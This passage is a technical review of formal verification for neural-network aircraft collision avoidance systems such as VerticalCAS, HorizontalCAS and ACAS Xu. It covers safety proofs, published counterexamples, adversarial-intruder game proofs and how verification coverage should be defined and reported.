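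To show that no advisory could resolve an encounter, one has to check every advisory that the system may give in that state and every advisory that may follow. Julian and colleagues excluded states in which no advisory was safeable. Teuber and colleagues also exclude these states, because they require the current advisory to be safe, but they apply this condition under the relative reading. The condition needs to be checked again under the absolute reading.

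The result can depend on how many later advisories the analysis considers. Suppose a level ownship is following "do not climb", and an intruder will reach the ownship's current altitude just as τ reaches zero, five seconds from now. CL1500 and DES1500 would each create only 86 ft of separation in that time if the pilot does the minimum the advisory requires. SCL2500 would create 127 ft, but the system is not allowed to issue it directly after "do not climb".

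The system can create 118 ft of separation by advising CL1500 for one second, SCL1500 for the next and SCL2500 for the last three, even though the NMAC looks unavoidable if one considers only the next advisory. This sequence works only if the pilot responds immediately each time. With a delay of even a second or two, the NMAC might be unavoidable, in which case no improvement to the network would help.

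If the table gives the same advisory as the network in the failing state, the problem comes from the table, but this doesn't prove that the table is wrong. In the model used to compute the table, an intruder almost never keeps exactly the same vertical rate for 20 seconds, and the advisory can change later. The table may therefore contain an advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it for 20 seconds against an intruder with a constant vertical rate.

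A fairer test is to run the whole encounter with the table choosing every advisory. If the encounter ends in an NMAC that other advisories would have prevented, the table is at fault for that encounter, as it was in the ACAS X prototype when "do not climb" put the ownship in the path of a descending intruder. The designers may have accepted the risk in exchange for fewer alerts, or the grid may be too coarse. Recomputing the table with a finer grid, and then with smaller penalties for alerts, would separate these explanations. Julian and colleagues searched the networks for counterexamples but did not search the table in the same way.

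If the table gives a different advisory from the network, and flying the encounter with the table's advice avoids the NMAC, the network's approximation is at fault. Such errors explain the counterexamples that Julian and colleagues found where the advice must switch between a descent and a climb at a single point.

The encounter model treats climbing and descending alike, so a table based on it should make matching errors when an encounter is turned upside down. But the DND network wrongly advised DES1500 in 133 counterexamples, while the DNC network wrongly advised CL1500 in only 47. For "clear of conflict", the counts were 249 and 438, respectively. Training does not force the networks to be symmetric in this way, so differences this large suggest that many of the failures come from the networks rather than the table. This evidence is indirect, because the counts also depend on how the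 researchers sliced the forbidden areas.

For the two trajectories published by Teuber and colleagues, the relative reading rules out only one of the four possible causes, an unresolvable encounter. The VerticalCAS table takes only a few minutes to compute, so anyone with the exact starting states could look up its advisories for those states and rerun both encounters with absolute rates.

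## Intruders that turn or change their climb rate

The proofs and counterexamples for VerticalCAS all involve intruders that hold a constant vertical rate. Real intruders turn, level off and react to other traffic. Researchers have proved some turn-advising networks safe when the intruder turns very slowly. Other proofs allow much stronger intruder manoeuvres, but they cover rules for advisories rather than networks, and some require the ownship to be more agile than the intruder.

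### HorizontalCAS and its narrow margin

HorizontalCAS, the horizontal counterpart of VerticalCAS, has five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. Its inputs describe the intruder's relative position and heading, and τ is the number of seconds until vertical separation is lost. Julian and Kochenderfer trained 40 networks for it, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and eight values of τ. They fixed the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s.

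This analysis uses the same reachability method as the one for VerticalCAS. In the basic case, the ownship turns at exactly 1.5°/s after a weak advisory and 3.5°/s after a strong one, and flies straight after "clear of conflict". The intruder always flies straight. Under these assumptions, the networks keep the aircraft at least 1046 ft apart horizontally once vertical separation is lost. The set of reachable cells stops changing 115 seconds later, so the guarantee has no time limit.

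To allow for less exact flying, Julian and Kochenderfer let every turn rate, including the intruder's, vary by up to δ in either direction. Even a slight increase in δ made an NMAC reachable. They then lowered the penalty for alerting in the score table and retrained the networks. The new networks alert more often and in a larger area around the ownship, and the proof then held for δ = 0.2°/s.

At 0.2°/s, the intruder turns only 8° in 40 seconds and ends up about 516 ft from its original straight path. The model used to compute the table lets the intruder turn at up to 1°/s, which would take it about 2,480 ft from that path in the same time. The safety proof for the retrained networks therefore covers only a fifth of the turn rate that the table was designed to handle.

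The proof also assumes that τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, falls by one every second until it reaches zero. An intruder that climbs or descends steadily fits this assumption, but one that levels off or starts to descend faster changes when separation is lost. VerticalCAS has the same problem with turns, which can change when horizontal separation is lost.

Late detection can also invalidate the safety proof. Julian and Kochenderfer tested this by starting encounters closer to the ownship. An NMAC was reachable when an intruder could first appear 10,000 ft straight ahead, but the networks were provably safe when the nearest starting point ahead was 11,600 ft away. At a closing speed of 385 ft/s, the extra 1,600 ft gives about four more seconds of warning.

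### Why the ownship needs an advantage

Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify HorizontalCAS when they gave both aircraft the same speed, partly because of their method. A pursuer directly behind an equally fast aircraft never closes the gap, but the algorithm rounds the reachable area outwards to whole cells every second. This brings the simulated intruder slightly closer each time, until it reaches an NMAC that could not happen in reality. In the main proof, the ownship is 15 ft/s faster than the intruder, which probably helps to offset this error.

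Smaller cells would reduce the rounding, but they can't help if the intruder really is as agile as the ownship. This is easiest to see in the vertical direction. With $a_O$ and $a_I$ for the vertical accelerations of the ownship and the intruder, the relative altitude $h$ obeys

$$\ddot h = a_I - a_O .$$

If the intruder can match every vertical acceleration of the ownship, it can keep their relative vertical acceleration at zero. Two aircraft that start level at the same altitude will then still be at the same altitude when they meet, whatever the advisory. A proof has to cover every flight that its assumptions allow, including this one.

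This can happen without hostile intent, for example when the intruder's pilot decides to climb at the same moment as the ownship's pilot. To exclude such cases, a proof must either limit the intruder's manoeuvres or assume something about how the two pilots coordinate.

### The version for small drones

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the method to an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They trained 50 networks on its table of turn advisories and analysed them for an ownship at 186 ft/s and an intruder at 142 ft/s. A grid of 6.86 million cells gave no clear result, but with 34.6 million cells they proved a separation of 1000 ft from an intruder that flies straight.

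They also analysed the score table itself, so readers can tell whether the network or the table limits the guarantee. The figures below are the horizontal separations they could prove. In the last two columns, the aircraft are already at the same altitude when the intruder comes into range.

| δ | Network | Table | Network, same altitude | Table, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°/s | 1000 ft | 781 ft | 2601 ft | 2756 ft |
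| 0.1°/s | 819 ft | 410 ft | 2545 ft | 1789 ft |
| 0.2°/s | 475 ft | 280 ft | 2438 ft | 1778 ft |
| 0.3°/s | – | – | 993 ft | 541 ft |
| 0.4°/s | – | – | 922 ft | 485 ft |
| 0.5°/s | – | – | 820 ft | 460 ft |

The networks have a larger proven margin than the table in every row but one. This suggests that compressing the table did not cause the proof to fail at 0.2°/s. It doesn't show that the networks fly more safely than the table, because each figure is only a lower limit and the rounding may affect the two differently.

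The same networks did less well in an open-loop check of robustness. Irfan and colleagues sampled about 1% of the regions in which the table gives a single advisory. The typical network was robust in 99.66% of the volume they tested, but one was robust in only 67.03%. The closed-loop proof still held, because a wrong advisory in a small region does not necessarily lead to an NMAC.

The proofs in both HorizontalCAS and this study are for an ownship that is faster than the intruder. The ACAS sXu table covers intruder speeds up to 1200 ft/s but ownship drone speeds only up to 472 ft/s, so the drone will often be the slower aircraft.

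### Collisions with an intruder that flies straight

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the 45 ACAS Xu networks used in the *Reluplex* study across their whole range of speeds. They assumed conditions that favour the system, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly. They still found collisions, usually within a minute of computation.

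Their method adds a step that rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so it is enough to run it on each of them, without analysing its layers. To keep that number manageable, the search runs backwards from the collisions:

1. The algorithm divides all states in which the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and have lost vertical separation into 1,267,200 small sets.
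2. For each set, it computes exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last turn command.
3. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and keeps only the ones in which a network would have given that command.
4. It repeats this until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active.

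If no earlier states remain for any set, the system with rounding is safe. If the search gets beyond 60,760 ft, it has found an encounter that begins normally and ends in an NMAC. Bak and Tran then replay this encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If the replay does not end in an NMAC, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the system with rounding is safe or finds a real failure of the original system.

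Four of the failures they published are:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Altitude | Final distance | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1113 ft/s | Same throughout | 309 ft | Turned right as soon as the intruder was in range |
| 114 ft/s | 1100 ft/s | Same throughout | 254 ft | Turned back into the intruder's path |
| 964 ft/s | 1198 ft/s | Same after 75 seconds | 498.5 ft | Kept turning right until the end |
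| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | Same throughout | Under 500 ft | Switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the NMAC |

Bak and Tran find the second case especially worrying because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. A calculation from the published starting state shows that the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 ft apart if the ownship had flown straight. Instead, the networks kept advising a right turn for nearly a minute.

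For the first case, Bak and Tran suggest that the system should react at a longer range, since the ownship is slow and collides even though it turns immediately. Range may not be the main problem, though. By the same kind of calculation, a weak left turn begun at the first advisory and held throughout would have kept the ownship more than 2,700 ft from the intruder's path, and a strong right turn would have kept it more than 2,500 ft away. The weak right turn, which lay between these two, was a poor choice because it led the ownship onto the path just as the intruder arrived.

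In the fourth case, the advisory reversed exactly when the intruder crossed directly behind the ownship. This probably comes from the way the networks represent direction. An intruder directly behind the ownship can have a bearing of either +180° or −180°, so when it drifts from one side to the other, its position barely changes but the input jumps from one end of the range to the other.

The third case is a near miss by only 1.5 ft, but it shows that speed alone does not protect the ownship. Bak and Tran had noticed that most failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so they tried to prove safety for fast ownships only. They succeeded for ownship speeds of 1000 to 1200 ft/s, after checking 3.7 million sets in about 32 minutes, but not for 950 to 1000 ft/s.

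1000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so few unmanned aircraft would benefit from this result. It also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way, so the original networks could still fail between the grid points.

These failures don't contradict the HorizontalCAS proof, which didn't cover the speeds at which the ACAS Xu networks fail. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s, as in that proof, the ACAS Xu networks with rounding were safe too. The analysis took about a minute.

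Ordinary simulation would rarely find such cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in an NMAC. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, about one in 21 million did. The slowest intruder in any simulated failure flew at 928 ft/s, while the backward search found a failure with an intruder at 390 ft/s. The paper's average speeds for the failures are 998 ft/s for the intruder and 133 ft/s for the ownship, although it at one point describes the typical failure as having a slow intruder and a fast ownship.

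A manoeuvring intruder may fly straight, so no further search is needed to establish that the ACAS Xu networks cannot be safe against all manoeuvring intruders over their full range of speeds.

### Ten encounters at the same altitude

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result for some of the same networks. They defined ten encounters in which both aircraft stay at the same altitude and would collide if neither turned. The aircraft meet head-on in one encounter and fly in roughly the same direction in the other nine. Only five of the 45 networks apply when τ is zero, and the analysis follows every switch between those five.

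Each encounter has fixed speeds and headings, but the ownship may start anywhere in a strip 10,000 ft by 400 ft. The verification tools nnenum and NNV each proved that no NMAC occurs in any of the ten encounters. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took about 39 hours.

This is consistent with Bak and Tran's findings because the speeds differ. In the encounter where the intruder catches up from behind, the ownship flies at 463 ft/s and the intruder at 900 ft/s. In Bak and Tran's failure of this kind, the speeds were 114 and 1100 ft/s. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not intend the ten encounters to cover all situations, and they leave turning, climbing and descending intruders to later work.

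The two tools also simulated slightly different systems. In two encounters, their advisories differed at one step, and when the intruder came from behind, the ownship's sideways position then differed by 243 ft on average. Both versions were safe, but the difference shows that a small numerical discrepancy can change which advisory is issued near the boundary between two.

### Vertical manoeuvres with a known plan

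To handle strong manoeuvres, other researchers studied which advisories are safe instead of analysing the network. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, who wrote *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (2017), were part of the team that independently checked ACAS X for the FAA. Their earlier analysis covered only intruders in straight flight.

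The new method splits an encounter into a horizontal and a vertical problem. The horizontal problem is to find when the aircraft could be within 500 ft of each other horizontally. In one example, where both aircraft fly in circles, they could be that close only between 11.2 and 20.7 seconds and between 43.5 and 53.0 seconds. The method then has to show vertical separation only during those two periods, because the aircraft may cross in altitude at any other time.

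For the vertical part, the user describes each aircraft's flight as a series of manoeuvres, each with a duration, a range of target vertical rates and limits on acceleration. The pilot may do anything within those limits. Kouskoulas and colleagues compute the highest and lowest altitudes each aircraft could reach at every moment. If the two ranges stay far enough apart whenever the aircraft might be close horizontally, no NMAC can occur. They checked the proof with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

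Whether an advisory is safe depends heavily on the limits assumed for the intruder's motion. Suppose both aircraft start level, the intruder is 600 ft above the ownship, and τ is 24 seconds. If the intruder can accelerate at up to g/8 but its vertical rate stays within 1000 ft/min in either direction, it will be at least 234 ft above the ownship's current altitude at τ = 0, so "do not climb" is safe. If its vertical rate can reach 1500 ft/min, it could be only 78 ft above that altitude, and the same advisory no longer guarantees separation.

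Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer object that this approach requires knowing the intruder's manoeuvres in advance. This is only partly a weakness, because a single manoeuvre with wide limits can represent many possible flights. But wide limits also produce wide altitude ranges, which may overlap after 20 or 30 seconds whatever the ownship does. The proof also no longer applies once the intruder exceeds the limits.

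### An intruder that may work against the ownship

Cleaveland and colleagues make no assumption about the order or timing of the intruder's manoeuvres. They model the encounter as a game between the ownship and the intruder. The intruder may choose the worst possible response, perhaps because its pilot is confused. The ownship wins if it avoids an NMAC for the whole encounter. A proof consists of a strategy for the ownship that wins against every choice the intruder can make.

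In the basic game with vertical manoeuvres, the intruder can accelerate at up to $c$ in either direction and may change its acceleration as often as it likes. The closing speed stays constant. Let $a_{lo}$ be the minimum acceleration for the advisory and $a_{max}$ the most that the ownship can achieve. The proof requires

$$a_{max} \ge a_{lo} + c .$$

The ownship uses $a_{lo}$ to carry out the advisory and the remaining $c$ to cancel the intruder's acceleration. If the intruder can accelerate at g/8, as in the VerticalCAS model, an advisory with a minimum of g/4 requires 3g/8, or about 12 ft/s², which is within the 16.2 ft/s² that the model allows pilots. If the intruder is following its own collision avoidance system and accelerates at g/4 in the wrong direction, the ownship needs g/2, which is almost exactly the limit.

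Under the winning strategy, the ownship accelerates at $a_{lo} + c$ in the advised direction until it reaches its target rate relative to the intruder, then keeps accelerating at $c$. ACAS X does not track the intruder's acceleration, so the strategy must assume that the intruder may be accelerating in the same direction as the ownship. Even if it isn't, 20 seconds at g/8 would add about 4,800 ft/min to the ownship's climb rate. The theorem doesn't cover a pilot who stops accelerating at 1500 ft/min, as pilots normally would after receiving CL1500.

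The games guarantee only that at least one response avoids an NMAC, and the pilot has to find it. Jeannin and colleagues' proof is stronger because it guarantees that every response that complies with a safe advisory avoids an NMAC.

A later game comes closer to normal operation. It puts an upper limit on the ownship's rate and lets the ownship adjust its acceleration when the relative rate is about to leave the advised range. It also uses safeable advisories, so that a mild instruction is acceptable if a stronger one can follow. With $a_{up}$ for the upper limit on the acceleration, the theorem requires

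$$a_{up} > a_{lo} + 2c .$$

Cleaveland and colleagues give g/2 as the usual value of $a_{up}$. With $a_{lo}$ at g/4, the theorem then applies only if the intruder's acceleration is less than g/8. The VerticalCAS model allows accelerations up to and including g/8, so the theorem does not cover intruders that accelerate at exactly that limit.

In another game, the intruder can change its closing speed by turning or by flying faster or slower. It may choose any closing speed from zero to a fixed maximum, but it may not turn around and chase the ownship. The ownship does not turn. A single countdown such as τ is no longer enough, because the intruder can arrive early or late. Suppose the intruder has 16,000 ft to go before it is within 500 ft of the ownship and is closing at 800 ft/s, which gives a τ of 20 seconds. If its closing speed could rise to 1,000 ft/s, it might arrive after 16 seconds.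 Since it could also slow down, the advisory has to keep the aircraft vertically separated from the 16-second mark onward.

None of the games lets the intruder change both its vertical rate and its closing speed. Combining horizontal manoeuvres with safeable advisories also remained future work.

### Testing a network against the games

It is unclear whether anyone had checked a neural network against these games by autumn 2026. Teuber and colleagues checked VerticalCAS against the earlier rules for intruders with constant velocity. Cleaveland and colleagues expected the curved boundaries of the safe regions to limit such checks, but Mosaic has since removed that obstacle.

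The logic would need some adjustment because VerSAILLE starts from a proof without a second player. One option would be to write the ownship's winning strategy into the model as a fixed rule, leaving only the intruder's choices open.

The basic game with vertical manoeuvres uses the same safe region as the game without them, because the ownship's extra acceleration cancels the intruder's. The game with manoeuvres also includes intruders that are level at one moment and climb at the next. Six of the eight larger VerticalCAS networks gave unsafe advice for level intruders, so they would fail in that game too.

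The DNC and DND networks passed for level intruders, but whether they would pass for intruders that turn or change their climb rate is still open. Checking this would require the same shifted target rates as checking for intruders that climb or descend steadily. Even if both networks passed, the guarantee would hold only while the system used those two networks and the pilot flew the winning strategy.

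## Defining coverage over the set of encounter geometries

Researchers have proved some VerticalCAS networks safe against level intruders, but none safe against intruders that climb, descend or change their vertical rate. A complete proof for level intruders would cover 0%, 2.6% or 100% of encounters, depending on how one defines coverage.

Verification coverage compares two sets of encounters. The required set $R$ contains the encounters in which the system must be safe, and the verified set $V$ contains those for which someone has proved that it is. With a measure μ, which assigns a size to each set, coverage is

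$$C = \frac{\mu(V \cap R)}{\mu(R)} .$$

Using $V \cap R$ keeps proofs about irrelevant encounters from raising $C$. Calculating $C$ requires choosing μ, deciding which encounters belong in $R$, and stating what the aircraft may do during the encounters in $V$.

### Measuring by volume

Volume is the simplest measure of coverage. For a given previous advisory, each VerticalCAS state is a point in a four-dimensional box whose dimensions are relative altitude, the ownship's vertical rate, the intruder's vertical rate and τ. Level intruders occupy the slice of the box where the intruder's rate is zero. This slice has no thickness in the intruder-rate dimension, so its four-dimensional volume is zero, and even a proof for every level intruder covers 0% of the box by volume.

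A proof for the slice where intruders fly exactly level does not extend to a band around it. Intruders within 100 ft/min of level flight take up 200 of the 12,000 ft/min in the intruder's rate range, or 1.7%, and counting them as covered would require a new check in which the intruder's rate varies from −100 to 100 ft/min. An intruder that descends at 100 ft/min loses 67 ft in 40 seconds, two thirds of the vertical limit for an NMAC. The network's advice may also change. A ReLU network's scores vary continuously, so an advisory that leads by a clear margin for a level intruder also leads for intruders that are almost level. But the margin shrinks to zero near the boundary between two advisories, so there may be no band, however narrow, in which the advice stays the same everywhere.

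Level intruders make up 2.6% of the score table's grid points, because the table stores 39 values of the intruder's vertical rate and only one of them is zero.

| Required set | Measure | Coverage of a complete proof for level intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders at any rate up to 6000 ft/min | Volume | 0% |
| Intruders at any rate up to 6000 ft/min | Grid points of the score table | 2.6% |
| Intruders within 100 ft/min of level | Volume | 0% |
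| Level intruders | Volume in the other three dimensions | 100% |

Volume is also a weak measure because most of the box is harmless. Suppose the intruder is level and the ownship keeps its vertical rate. The aircraft will be in an NMAC when τ reaches 0 only if $h$ is within 100 ft of $v_O\tau$. For any ownship rate and any τ, this is a 200 ft window in an altitude range of 16,000 ft, or 1.25%. In the other 98.75% of states, the aircraft pass safely without any instruction, so a system that never gave one would have 98.75% coverage as long as both aircraft flew straight. Doubling the altitude range would raise its coverage to 99.4%.

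A high coverage percentage may only mean that the required set of encounter geometries extends far beyond the dangerous region. Reporting coverage separately for aircraft on a collision course avoids this problem. Measuring coverage by volume also treats all states as equally likely, unlike the probabilistic guarantees in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021).

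### A grid that covers more than its area suggests

The proof by Julian and Kochenderfer uses a smaller range of states than the score table. Their grid covers relative altitudes up to 3000 ft, compared with 8000 ft in the table, and ownship rates up to 2500 ft/min, compared with 6000 ft/min. Its share of the table's rectangle is

$$\frac{3000}{8000} \times \frac{2500}{6000} = 15.6\% .$$

The altitude limit makes little difference, even though the proof seems to omit more than four fifths of the possible starting states. When the intruder is level, only the ownship's motion changes the relative altitude, and at 2500 ft/min it changes by at most 1667 ft in 40 seconds. An intruder that starts 5000 ft above is still more than 3300 ft above at τ = 0, so no NMAC is possible then.

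If the two aircraft then stay close horizontally, the intruder might later come within 3000 ft. It would have to enter the grid through the upper edge, and the proof includes intruders that enter there at any time. Counting all altitudes as covered for this reason raises the share to 2500/6000, or 41.7%.

The limit on the ownship's rate leaves a gap in the proof, because Julian and Kochenderfer describe nothing similar for an ownship that enters the grid from a faster climb or descent. For example, the proof does not cover an ownship that climbs at 6000 ft/min towards a level intruder 4000 ft above and reaches its altitude exactly at τ = 0, although this encounter is within the table's range. The collision should be easy to prevent, since braking at g/4 stops the climb within about 12 seconds and 620 ft.

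Both percentages are based on each encounter's state at τ = 40, when the system first becomes active. The proof may cover a different share of states at τ = 10, because it includes only the later states that an encounter could reach from the assumed starting points.

### Encounters that no advisory can resolve

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, and the sensors first detect the intruder at τ = 3. If the pilot accelerates at g/3, the minimum for the strongest advisories, the ownship gains only 48 ft of vertical separation before the aircraft meet, so no network can prevent an NMAC.

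If such encounters stay in the required set, even a perfect network has less than 100% coverage, and readers can't tell how much of the shortfall the network causes. Leaving them out without saying so is worse, because it can make a poorer system look better. The following example uses invented numbers to compare a system that detects intruders early with one that detects them late, over 1000 equally weighted encounters.

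| | Early detection | Late detection |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 900 | 780 |
| Resolvable, but not proved safe | 50 | 20 |
| Unresolvable | 50 | 200 |
| Coverage of all encounters | 90% | 78% |
| Coverage of resolvable encounters | 94.7% | 97.5% |

Late detection makes 150 more encounters unresolvable. The system is then provably safe in fewer encounters, but in a higher percentage of the resolvable ones. A coverage statement should therefore give the number or share of unresolvable encounters alongside that percentage.

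It should also define "unresolvable", because the number depends on how quickly the pilot responds and how many later advisories the analysis considers.

Teuber and colleagues exclude unresolvable encounters by checking only states in which the current advisory is safe if the pilot follows it to the end. But this also excludes many encounters that are easy to resolve. Suppose the current advisory is "do not climb" (DNC), the ownship is level, and the intruder is level 300 ft below with 20 seconds left. "Do not climb" allows the pilot to descend at any rate, including into the intruder, so it is not safe. The check for the DNC network therefore skips this state, even though "do not descend" would resolve the encounter at once.

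One can estimate how much this leaves out. "Do not climb" is safe against a level intruder if

$$h > 100 + \frac{\max(0, v_O)^2}{2a_{lo}},$$

with $h$ in feet, $v_O$ in ft/s and $a_{lo}$ equal to g/4. The fraction is the height that a climbing ownship still gains before it levels off. It is 621 ft for an ownship climbing at 6000 ft/min, and averages about 104 ft over the whole range of ownship rates, since it is zero for an ownship that is level or descending. The condition therefore holds in about 49% of level states.

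The proof for the DNC network covers at most that share, and by symmetry so does the proof for the DND network. The actual share is smaller because the proof does not apply where the network outputs "clear of conflict", which it probably does in much of the harmless part of the box.

### What the aircraft may do after the start

A starting state does not determine how an encounter continues, so coverage also depends on what may happen next.

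Let $B$ be the set of behaviours that a proof allows for the intruder, the pilot and the sensors. The verified set $V_B$ contains a starting state only if no combination of behaviours in $B$ leads from it to an NMAC. Allowing more behaviours can only remove states from $V_B$. Assuming a more cooperative intruder or a more precise pilot can therefore raise coverage without any change to the network.

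The analysis of the smaller VerticalCAS networks is an extreme example because it gives a single verdict for all starting states. Its coverage drops from the whole grid to zero if the pilot's acceleration is allowed to vary too much.

Coverage of behaviours is hard to express as a percentage, because a set of possible flight paths has no obvious volume. A list of the limits is more informative, such as the highest turn rate that the proof allows for the intruder.

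A coverage statement must also name the networks that passed. Of the eight larger networks that Teuber and colleagues checked, two were safe for level intruders. The system uses some networks more often than others, so this result does not mean 25% coverage. An encounter normally begins with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, and Teuber and colleagues did not check the network for that case, so their proof covers no normal encounter from its first advisory onwards.

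### Counting neurons, grid points or named encounters

Other measures of coverage are easier to compute than the share of encounters proven safe, but each can reach 100% for a system that causes an NMAC.

Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's units that at least one test activates. It adapts a measure from conventional aviation software, where developers check how much of their code the tests execute, because a line that no test reaches may point to a missing test or an unnecessary function. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, argues that such measures don't work for neural networks, because 100% is too easy to reach and the tests may still miss unintended behaviour or gaps in the requirements and data. Cofer also points out that individual neurons and weights do not represent design choices traceable to a requirement.

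A network with the output max(0, $x$) + max(0, −$x$) has two units. Testing it at $x$ = 1 and $x$ = −1 activates both, so two tests give 100% neuron coverage even though the network has infinitely many possible inputs. Similarly, tests with only level intruders could activate all 270 units of a larger VerticalCAS network and leave descending intruders untested.

Grid coverage is more demanding. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports checking new vertical networks at all 4,053,465 points of the score table for each previous advisory. Wherever a network's advisory differs from the table's, the system uses the table's, so the system agrees with the table at 100% of these points. The intruder is level at only one in 39 of them, so the check also covers climbing and descending intruders.

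A network can agree with the table and still be unsafe. One that copied the ACAS Xa prototype's table at every point would have 100% grid coverage and still advise "do not climb" in the encounter where Jeannin and colleagues found that this advice leads to an NMAC.

Grid coverage also leaves out the states between the points. The 39 intruder rates are 316 ft/min apart on average, a difference that changes the intruder's altitude by 105 ft over 20 seconds. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* acknowledges that its check establishes agreement only point by point. It also describes an earlier study of ACAS Xu that checked 304,000 continuous boxes instead. That study covered the states between points, but only for τ = 0 and one pair of aircraft speeds.

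Combination coverage divides each input into intervals and counts how many combinations of intervals contain at least one test. Stefani and colleagues first chose intervals 200 ft/min wide for the intruder's vertical rate. Two intruders that start at the same altitude, with rates at opposite ends of such an interval, are 100 ft apart in altitude after 30 seconds. One may cause an NMAC while the other passes safely, but a test of either counts as covering both.

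Even a percentage of continuous volume may have little to do with safety. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes a method for finding inputs that are certain to produce a chosen output. The paper applies it to nine small VerticalCAS networks that take the intruder's rate as an input, to find where they advise "clear of conflict". For each network, between 6 and 18 flat-sided shapes covered about 90 to 93% of that region. A network that never gave an instruction could have 100% coverage by this measure.

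The last alternative is a list of named encounters, such as "head-on" and "overtaking". Pilots and regulators can easily understand such a list, and it can reveal real faults. Cofer's slides summarise a study by Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), who used the verification tool Marabou on a Boeing network that plans avoidance manoeuvres. The ownship always turned away from the intruder, as intended, when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2750 m apart, but it did not always do so when an oncoming intruder was at a specified minimum distance. Cofer lists coverage of the input space as an open question for this work.

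A category such as "overtaking" includes encounters at very different speeds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved some of the ACAS Xu networks safe in one overtaking encounter, while Bak and Tran found an NMAC in another, with a slower ownship and a faster intruder. Marking "overtaking" as covered after the first result would have hidden the second. "Head-on" includes level, climbing and descending intruders, so it has the same problem for a vertical system unless the list also specifies vertical rates.

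### How much the competition benchmark spans

VerticalCAS is one of 12 benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give these starting conditions:

| Input | Starting values | Full range in the score table |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −133 to −129 ft | −8000 to 8000 ft |
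| Ownship's vertical rate | −19.5, −22.5, −25.5 or −28.5 ft/s | −100 to 100 ft/s |
| Intruder's vertical rate | 0 | −100 to 100 ft/s |
| τ | 25 s | 0 to 40 s |
| Previous advisory | Clear of conflict | Nine advisories |

The altitude interval is 4 ft wide, or 0.025% of the table's range. The ownship's rate and τ take only single values, so the set has zero volume even among level intruders. If the set included all ownship rates between −28.5 and −19.5 ft/s and a full second of τ, it would contain about one part in 3.6 million of the level states for one previous advisory.

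*Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) reports that only four of the nine advisories can occur in the benchmark: "clear of conflict", CL1500, SCL1500 and SCL2500. As a result, the benchmark uses few of the networks. Unlike the networks in the main proofs, these have five hidden layers of 20 units.

The benchmark also uses a different safety condition, which requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 ft apart vertically during the first ten seconds, while τ falls from 25 to 15. This check stops 15 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally, so a violation is not itself an NMAC, and an encounter that passes can still end in one.

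From some starting states, no response the benchmark allows can avoid a violation, so a violation there does not point to a fault in the networks. For example, the ownship may start out descending at 28.5 ft/s with the intruder 133 ft below, the largest gap in the set. Even if the ownship accelerates upwards at g/3, the hardest response allowed, from the first second, the gap shrinks to 96 ft after three seconds. If the pilot keeps climbing at 1500 ft/min, the aircraft are more than 600 ft apart at τ = 0.

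CORA, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition, checked each of the four ownship descent rates with two models of the pilot. When the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA verified the two slower descents and found violations for the two faster ones. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, CORA verified only the slowest descent. Each check took less than a quarter of a second.

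Sasaki and colleagues present the competition as an overview of what current tools can do, and a small, fast benchmark suits that purpose. Its results give almost no information about how much of the VerticalCAS input space is safe.

### A template for a coverage statement

A coverage statement needs to be detailed enough for readers to check whether it includes a particular encounter. The template below is filled in for Teuber and colleagues' proof for level intruders. The required set is the full range of the score table, because the system was designed for that range.

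| Item | Entry for the VerticalCAS level-flight proof |
|---|---|
| System | The larger VerticalCAS networks, with four inputs and 270 ReLUs each |
| Networks proved safe | DNC and DND. Six others failed, and the "clear of conflict" network was not checked |
| Failure ruled out | An NMAC |
| Required set | Relative altitude within ±8000 ft, both vertical rates within ±6000 ft/min, τ from 0 to 40 s, and all nine previous advisories |
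| Unresolvable encounters | Excluded but not counted, along with resolvable encounters in which the current advisory is no longer safe |
| Verified set | States with a level intruder, τ from 6 to 40 s, and a current advisory of "do not climb" or "do not descend" that is safe to follow to the end |
| Intruder's behaviour | Keeps a vertical rate of exactly zero and does not turn or change speed |
| Pilot's behaviour | Responds immediately, with at least the minimum acceleration, and follows each advisory until the next one |
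| Sensors | No errors |
| Duration | Unlimited within the ranges above, as long as the system issues only these two advisories |
| Coverage of the required set, by volume | 0% |
| Coverage of level states, by volume | At most 41% for each of the two networks, or 9% if all nine previous advisories count equally |
| Known failures outside the verified set | Both networks can give unsafe advice when the intruder climbs or descends, if advised rates are relative to the intruder |

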